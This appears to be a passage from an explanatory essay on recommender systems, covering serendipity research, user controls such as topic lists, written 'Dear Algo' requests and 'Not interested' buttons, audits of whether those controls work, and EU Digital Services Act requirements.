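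All these effects were small relative to the differences between individuals. Sun and colleagues also made dozens of comparisons, so a few would look significant by chance. The difference in film pages viewed (p = 0.047) is especially doubtful.

### What people mean by a lucky find

Diversity is fairly easy to calculate, but serendipity is not, partly because researchers define it in conflicting ways. Many require an item to be both relevant, measured as similarity to a person's past choices, and unexpected, measured as distance from those same choices. Others measure unexpectedness as low popularity or as difference from what a very basic recommender would suggest.

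In *What Is Serendipity?*, Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) interviewed 17 people in Belgium about discoveries they had made through recommendations. They concluded that people experience serendipity when they come across something without looking for it and find it fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. Each of these qualities can take several forms. For example, something can be refreshing because it is new, differs from the person's usual choices, or revives an old interest, as when one man heard a Taylor Swift song on TikTok and became a fan again.

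One interviewee bought moccasins that the shopping site Zalando had suggested. He would never have considered the style, but he grew to like it. Binst and colleagues call this taste-broadening serendipity. Another man used Spotify to find a new wave band from Belarus, and he and his friends now go to a festival in The Hague every year. They call this taste-deepening serendipity, because he already liked that kind of music. A measure based on distance from past choices would count the shoes as serendipity but not the band.

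The researchers asked participants for examples of valuable discoveries, so the interviews provide little evidence of how often such discoveries happen. Many participants struggled to remember any recommendation that had improved their lives. One woman became a vegetarian after Netflix showed her a documentary about twins with different diets, but she also said that the unusual items at the top of her screen were sometimes really bad.

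### Asking people about serendipity

If serendipity is an experience, the obvious way to measure it is to ask users about it. According to *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026), many studies use a general questionnaire called ResQue. Its designers expected people to confuse serendipity with novelty, so they recommend using its novelty questions as a substitute. Those questions can't distinguish a wonderful surprise from an unfamiliar item that bored the user. Other researchers wrote their own questions, so two systems reported to increase serendipity may have produced different experiences.

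Binst and Smets developed a questionnaire with separate scales for the different forms of serendipity. They tested the wording in interviews with 27 people, who thought aloud while answering questions about a session they had just spent on a service such as Instagram or Spotify. They revised the wording after every nine interviews.

The interviews showed how easily people misunderstand such questions. Some did not know the phrase "hidden gem". When asked about their past, some thought of their childhood and others of videos they had seen before. The hardest problem was asking whether an encounter was unplanned. Someone who opens an app for entertainment and sees a funny video may say that the session went as intended, even though she had not planned to see that video. Binst and Smets advise researchers to specify whether they are asking about the session or a single item.

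This kind of testing shows that people understand the questions, but not whether a high score predicts anything later, such as whether Ruth will still be listening to choirs in a year. An answer given just after a session is also poor evidence about tastes that develop slowly, because on her first evening with the choir Ruth would have called it unexpected and unpleasant.

### Recommendations on the side

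People may be more likely to make a lucky find while they are busy with something else. *RecField* (Oku, 2026) tested this with 57 people in Japan who used a website to arrange films into collections on a large canvas. For 29 of them, the site also suggested related films for each collection. Someone who grouped several Studio Ghibli films might see other films directed by Hayao Miyazaki. Participants marked films that interested them as favourites, then rated up to five of these from 1 to 5.

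| Question | With suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The system sometimes leads to unexpected films | 3.59 | 3.07 |
| Seeing this film here made me want to watch it | 4.02 | 3.61 |
| Discovering this film broadened my preferences | 3.16 | 2.61 |
| I would not normally discover this type of film | 2.07 | 1.80 |

Only the second and third differences were statistically significant. The suggestions did not significantly change how people rated the system as a whole, and both groups found their favourites fairly predictable.

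People in the first group rated 108 favourites, of which only 15 (14%) came directly from the suggestions. The other 93 still outscored the second group's favourites by almost as much, both in making people want to watch them and in broadening their preferences. Oku thinks the suggestions prompted people to remember other films, search for them and look again at ones they had already placed. If so, a service that counts only clicks on its recommendations would miss most of their effect.

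Other explanations are possible. People with suggestions had seen fewer of their favourites before, and people are naturally keener to watch films they haven't seen. The analysis also treats several ratings from one person as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. Finally, people reported "broadened my preferences" after a task that Oku suggested should take about ten minutes, and nobody checked what they watched in the following weeks.

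### Is planned serendipity a contradiction?

In *Serendipity in Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, Smets, Michiels and colleagues (2022) accept that designers can't guarantee serendipity but argue that the surroundings can make it more likely. Libraries have long done this by displaying some books facing outwards, which makes visitors more likely to stumble on an interesting one than if they could see only the spines. The find is still serendipitous even though a librarian planned the display, because the visitor didn't plan to find that book.

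Smets and colleagues list many features of a recommender besides its ranking algorithm that might help people explore and make chance discoveries, such as mixing genres in one row, linking each film to its director's other work, and showing reviews that make people slow down. Most of these proposals still need testing. They give people more ways to move through a catalogue, which may matter as much as choosing better items for the first screen.

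The objection is stronger when a service picks a particular item because it predicts that Ruth will be pleasantly surprised. She still didn't plan the encounter, and her pleasure is just as real. But she may stop thinking of it as luck if she learns that a record company paid for the placement. Companies also want serendipity for their own reasons, such as selling more niche products, and the finds that help them do this may not be ones she values later.

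Even an honest service controls only part of what is needed to broaden someone's taste. Binst and Smets point out that a more diverse list of films will do so only if the viewer is open to something new and the unusual films intrigue her. If Ruth is tired one evening and wants another baking clip, she probably won't welcome a choir clip, however carefully the service chose it.

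## How people can direct their own recommendations

If Ruth is tired and wants a baking clip instead of a choir, it would often be simpler for her to tell the service than to leave it to guess. Large services now offer several ways to do this, and the table orders them by how much of the decision they give the user.

| Control | What Ruth decides | What the service still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting to one item | That she doesn't want this one | Which other items are similar enough to drop |
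| Editing topics | Which subjects she wants more or less of | How much more or less |
| Resetting her history | That the model should start again | How it learns from her next choices |
| Instructing the feed in words | What she wants, in her own terms | How to interpret the request and how much weight to give it |
| Choosing another ranking algorithm | Which rule orders the items | Which algorithms are on offer |
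| Turning profiling off | That her past behaviour should not count | What to show her instead |

Reacting to an item is quick but ambiguous. Hiding a short video on Facebook helps the system show fewer similar ones, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*. If Ruth hides a baking video only because she dislikes the presenter, she may see fewer baking videos from other presenters too.

A reset is more drastic, but its effect may not last. The news recommender researcher Trattner (2026) explains in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that after an Instagram reset, the user's later behaviour starts to personalise the recommendations again. If baking clips still play automatically whenever Ruth's phone rings, her new record may soon look like the old one.

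Some services let people switch to a different feed. Meta's *User Control* lists a Facebook tab for friends' updates and, on Meta's text-based network Threads, custom feeds that people build from topics or accounts they select. On the social network Bluesky, people can also use feeds that outsiders have built, so the company does not set the rules for every feed.

### Topic lists and written requests

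TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) introduced Manage Topics, which lets people adjust how often the feed recommends each of more than ten broad subjects, such as travel or sports. These settings can't remove a subject entirely. To do that, people can use keyword filters, which block videos containing a given word, or a newer version that also covers synonyms.

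Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a tool called Your Algorithm. It shows people an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations. They can ask for more or less of each topic or type in new ones. The tool launched for Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026. Some posts now have a label, such as "From Running", that shows which interest led to them.

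Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* gives a reason for such tools in a passage linked to a post by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri. The passage suggests that people feel less agency as software gets better at predicting what they want, and notes that the main feeds now mostly show posts from accounts people never chose to follow. But Instagram's tool can't be used to see more posts from the accounts a person does follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*).

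Threads users can adjust their feeds with a public post. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a person writes "Dear Algo" followed by what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds.

Facebook added written requests to its main feed and Reels in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested". Such a question could help Ruth, because she could explain that the presenter was the problem.

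### How a request becomes part of the ranking

A recommender ranks items by number, so engineers have to turn Ruth's words into one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, do this by having a language model judge in advance whether people who made various requests would approve of various items. They then train smaller models, which represent requests and items as vectors, to approximate those judgements. When Ruth types a request, the system needs to run a language model only once, to compute the vector for her words. The predicted approval then becomes one more term in the usual weighted sum:

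score = usual score + w × predicted approval

Suppose Ruth asks for slow films about people who make things, and the system ranks each film by its usual score plus w times her predicted approval. A mountaineering film has a usual score of 0.9 and a predicted approval of 0.1, while a film about a bell foundry has a usual score of 0.6 and a predicted approval of 0.9. If w is 0.3, the mountaineering film ranks first, by 0.93 to 0.87. If w is 0.5, the bell foundry film ranks first, by 1.05 to 0.95. Ruth's past behaviour affects both rankings because it determines the usual score.

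Reweighting can only help if the candidates include something suitable. If Ruth asks for Bulgarian choirs and none of the 500 videos that reach the full model features a choir, no value of w will make the system recommend one.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Meta system behind Instagram's Your Algorithm. A language model reads a condensed record of a person's recent activity and proposes interests in words. The system then searches the person's history for events that support each interest, and drops any interest with fewer than three supporting events. This minimum makes the list more accurate but less complete. It raised the share of listed interests that matched a reference list from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of the reference list that the system found from 46.2% to 28.7%.

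An interest that Ruth types in herself needs no supporting history. If she adds "Bulgarian choirs", the system goes through these steps:

1. It searches for suitable videos by keyword and by vector similarity, and can also use a generative model. If she has watched anything relevant before, it looks for videos that appeal to people who watched the same things.
2. It discards the ones that are off topic and adds the rest to the ordinary candidates.
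3. It temporarily raises their scores, and may reserve a few of the top places for them.
4. It counts how many choir videos she has recently seen from any source. If she has seen many, it promotes them less, and if she has seen few, it looks for more.

Ruth's responses go into the ordinary training data, so the recommender may eventually suggest choirs without this help. The fourth step is relevant to tastes that develop slowly. It goes by how much content related to an interest Ruth has recently seen, so a few early skips need not stop the system from showing her more.

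### When an instruction conflicts with later clicks

Trattner gives the example of someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness. Suppose the person tells the service to stop and then opens one more article about it. Trattner asks what should happen when an instruction conflicts with what the person does next.

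Ruth has a milder version of the problem. She asks the service to stop recommending baking clips, and it subtracts w from the predicted response to each one. The model predicts 0.45 for the best documentary and 0.60 for the best baking clip. A week later her sister sends her a baking clip. Ruth watches it and four more that play automatically, and the prediction for the best baking clip rises to 0.80.

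| | Documentary | Baking clip, w = 0.3 | Baking clip, w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she gives the instruction | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| After the five clips | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With the lower weight, one evening cancels the instruction, although nobody told Ruth that it could lapse. Baking clips return to the top of her screen, she plays more of them, and the prediction rises further. With the higher weight, the instruction holds whatever she does, because a predicted response can't exceed 1 and any weight above 0.55 therefore keeps every baking clip below that documentary.

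There is a good case for following a user's instruction when it conflicts with their clicks. Instructions are one of the few ways a second-order desire can affect the ranking. Daniel, who plays ambient music and wishes he didn't, might ask for more songs with words. His clicks will contradict the request for a while because he still has the habit he is trying to change. A service that followed his clicks would overrule him when his behaviour is a poor guide to what he wants.

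But people also forget what they have asked for, or ask for things they don't end up watching. A viewer might block opera after one dull evening, come to love it on the radio, and never learn that the service has been leaving it out. Or she might ask for lectures because she likes to think of herself as someone who watches them, and then skip every one. A service that strictly followed her requests would keep recommending lectures.

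Trattner proposes letting people say how long an instruction lasts and how strict it is. A pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the person deliberately changes it. The service could adapt a softer request to "show less" to the person's behaviour, as long as the request's meaning is clear. It should also explain what it will show instead.

This seems right, though it would help to know where the later clicks came from. If Ruth watched the clips because they autoplayed, they are weak evidence that she has changed her mind. If she searched for baking on three separate evenings, that was deliberate too, and the service could ask whether she still wants the ban, which would settle more than another month of viewing data.

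In Meta's system, explicit edits take precedence over anything the model infers later, so an interest that Ruth removes should stay off her list until she puts it back. Videos about it may still appear, because the ordinary recommender still ranks the videos. Trattner notes that, according to Meta, Facebook combines written instructions with existing signals. Guo and colleagues also tested an addition to Instagram's filter that pushes down videos similar to a removed interest. The existing filter had let some removed interests reappear on the same day, and the addition reduced their number by 11.8%. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Meta did not disclose how Threads weights requests or handles conflicts between them.

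### Do the buttons work?

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t For You*, tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts. They had an account watch cooking videos, copied its viewing history to several new accounts, and had the copies respond to cooking videos in different ways. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for each copy that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested" on every cooking video. The last figure was about the same as for an account with no history.

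The researchers then ran fifteen longer trials, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, pressing the button reduced the number of videos on a topic significantly more than skipping did. These results may understate the button's effect, because the accounts watched each video before pressing it. But people may not know the button exists, since they have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find it.

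In the last stage, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. Among accounts that had only skipped it, the topic came back in 11 of the 15 trials, meaning that those that resumed watching received significantly more of it than those that kept skipping. It came back less often for accounts that had used the "Not Interested" button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse and worry about people who are trying to give something up, but it could also be called a correct response to new behaviour. Someone who pressed the button on betting videos as part of quitting would want it to stay in effect, while someone who was bored with cooking for a month might want the topic back.

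Mosnar and colleagues warn that bots' behaviour is often artificial and lacks the diversity of real users' behaviour. *Does This Button Work?* (2022), an audit by Ricks and McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation, compared volunteers who used YouTube's controls with others who did not, and found much weaker effects. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. The two audits differ in platform, year and definition of an unwanted video, so they do not show that TikTok's button is better.

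### Do topic lists and written requests work?

Meta's own figures for Instagram are fairly encouraging. On the day people declared new interests, they received a matching video for an average of 79.6% of their new interests, excluding people who watched ten videos or fewer afterwards. A separate AI model classified 87.2% of the videos the system had matched to a declared interest as on topic.

Some of those interests would have received a video anyway. When Guo and colleagues removed the special treatment one part at a time in a randomised test, the share fell as follows:

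| Part removed | Fall in same-day delivery (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Higher scores for the new interest | 8.7 |
| Reserved places at the top | 11.1 |
| Dedicated search for candidates | 13.7 |
| All three | 33.5 |

Roughly 46% of new interests would have had a match without any of these parts, although the test used a slightly narrower definition of delivery than the one behind the 79.6% figure. Each part's contribution also depends on the order in which the parts are removed. One matching video in a day is a low standard, since Ruth might reasonably expect more than a single choir video.

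People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their declared interests, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they also skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. The comparisons were not randomised, and some of the skipped videos were probably off topic. Still, the pattern is consistent with people sometimes asking for videos that they approve of but don't watch as much. If the feature were judged by watch time alone, it might appear to have made the feed worse.

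Guo and colleagues also asked 393 users to check the interests the system had inferred for them, and the users rated about 88.5% of these interests accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected videos they had watched without being interested in the subject, and another 29% reflected passing interests. When an interest was wrong, the system had usually recorded the user's behaviour correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. An editable list lets people correct these mistakes.

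Research prototypes also shift recommendations in the direction users intend. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) gave seven collaborative filtering models for clothing, film trailers and music a text profile that users can edit. When tested offline, the models kept most of their ranking quality, and adding or deleting an interest changed the recommendations as intended. Carroll and colleagues tested written requests with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for logging and reviewing films. The users felt more in control and more satisfied. Their engagement did not fall, but 19 people are too few to detect a small drop.

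### How many people use them

There are few good figures on how many people use these controls. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier studies as evidence that few people adopt them, because they are hard to use or have little effect. Instagram's delivery figures come from people who had already declared an interest, so they don't show how many users overall adopt the controls.

TikTok reports that people have used its keyword filters on more than 200 million words. If this counts the words people entered, and each person could enter at most 100, then roughly 2 million to 200 million people could have used the filters. That is about 0.2% to 20% of TikTok's more than one billion monthly users.

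### Recommendations that are supposed to be wrong

All these controls require Ruth to know what she wants to change. *SteerEval* (2026) lists reasons people might steer a recommender, including correcting a mistake, escaping a narrow feed and pursuing long-term goals for self-actualisation (becoming the person one wants to be). The last is the hardest to put into a request, because people may not yet know which goals suit them.

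In 2016 Bart Knijnenburg and colleagues proposed recommenders for self-actualisation, which would help people develop their tastes as well as satisfy them. Alongside the usual suggestions, the system would show lists of items it predicts the person will hate, items for which it can't predict the person's reaction, items few people have tried, and items that divide opinion.

Such lists are fairly easy to produce. To find films Ruth might hate, the system could look for those it predicts she would rate far below their average. A concert film of the Bulgarian choir would qualify if it averages 4.3 stars and the model predicts 1.9 for Ruth. To find films whose ratings the system can't predict reliably, engineers could train the model five times on different samples of the data and see where its predictions vary widely. A film with predictions of 4.6, 1.8, 3.9, 2.2 and 4.5 would go on this list,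 but one with five predictions close to 3.4 would not, even though both average about 3.4 stars.

Unlike the items in an exploring feed, these suggestions would be labeled honestly. If Ruth is told that she is predicted to hate the choir, a bad first evening won't surprise her, and she may listen more patiently or enjoy proving the prediction wrong. That could help with tastes that develop slowly, which serendipity re-ranking tends to miss.

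The idea has more theory than evidence behind it. *Testing a recommender system for self-actualization* (2018) proposes a test but reports no results. The closest evidence is from the MovieLens experiment, where showing a broader row of films did not lead people with narrow tastes to rate more varied films. A list of films that Ruth is expected to hate would appeal to her less than that row, and most of the predictions would be correct.

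### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give people some control over their recommendations. Trattner summarises the two main provisions. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how people can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering items, it must let people directly choose the one they prefer and change their choice. Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines that the EU designates as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users there. For each of their recommenders, they must offer at least one option that does not use profiling.

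The law lets a platform keep the profiled feed as the default, and Article 38 does not specify what the alternative should be or require it to be good. If turning profiling off gives Ruth a screen of whatever is popular nationwide, she will probably turn it back on. Daniel may not want to turn it off, because he doesn't mind a service knowing his tastes. He objects only when it keeps recommending things that suit just one of them. Neither article gives people a general right to a full reset.

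A platform can also technically comply while making the choice tedious. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a direct way to choose a feed without profiling, and to preserve that choice when they closed the app. Until then, the apps had kept returning users to the profiled feed.

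The European Commission goes further for children. Its 2025 guidelines recommend letting them reset their recommendations completely and permanently, and giving feedback buttons swift and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess whether platforms meet their duty to protect minors. Trattner would extend the principle of lasting effects to adults, possibly through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission is still preparing.

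He also suggests how to test whether controls work as promised. Regulators could check whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Kaplan and colleagues' copied accounts would be well suited to this, because a copy that never received the instruction shows what the feed would have contained without it.

### Would people only ask for more of the same?

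A sceptic could say that few people will use these controls, and that those who do will use them to entrench the tastes they already have. Ruth can add mountaineering to her list and remove everything that bores her, but she can't ask for Bulgarian choirs if she has never heard of them. On this view, a list of interests is worse than an ordinary recommender, which sometimes shows people things they wouldn't have thought to request.

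The second half of this objection is partly right. Brown argues for more user control and better explanations, but also worries that people who choose everything themselves will miss suggestions they needed. However, people can ask for unfamiliar things in general terms, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of a request for respectful posts from a different perspective. They can also borrow someone else's request. If Ruth's friend posted "Dear Algo, show me more Bulgarian choirs" on Threads, Ruth could repost it, much as she borrowed the recording. Each request lasts three days, so she would have to repost it four times to cover her ten evenings.

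There is little direct evidence on whether controls narrow people's tastes. The diversity slider on MovieLens did not noticeably narrow people's ratings, though that was one small experiment on a site for film enthusiasts. Meta limits how much of the feed any one declared interest can fill. After it began counting exposure in real time and adjusted how strongly it limited repeated topics, its measure of days on which a single interest dominated the feed fell by 15.4%.

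The objection that few people use these controls is harder to answer. Use may grow, because written requests take less effort than menus and a follow-up question reaches people who would never open the settings. The few people who do give instructions can also help the rest, as survey respondents do. If many of them remove an interest that the system inferred only from videos they watched, engineers can make the system less likely to infer that interest from viewing alone for all users.

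The people who most need a control may be the least likely to use it. Someone who opens a video app late at night because she is too tired for anything else is not going to write instructions for it. Trattner accepts that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. A service could ask her at a better time, such as a Sunday morning, whether she wants baking clips to stop autoplaying at eleven at night, and then keep to her answer when she is tempted to play another.
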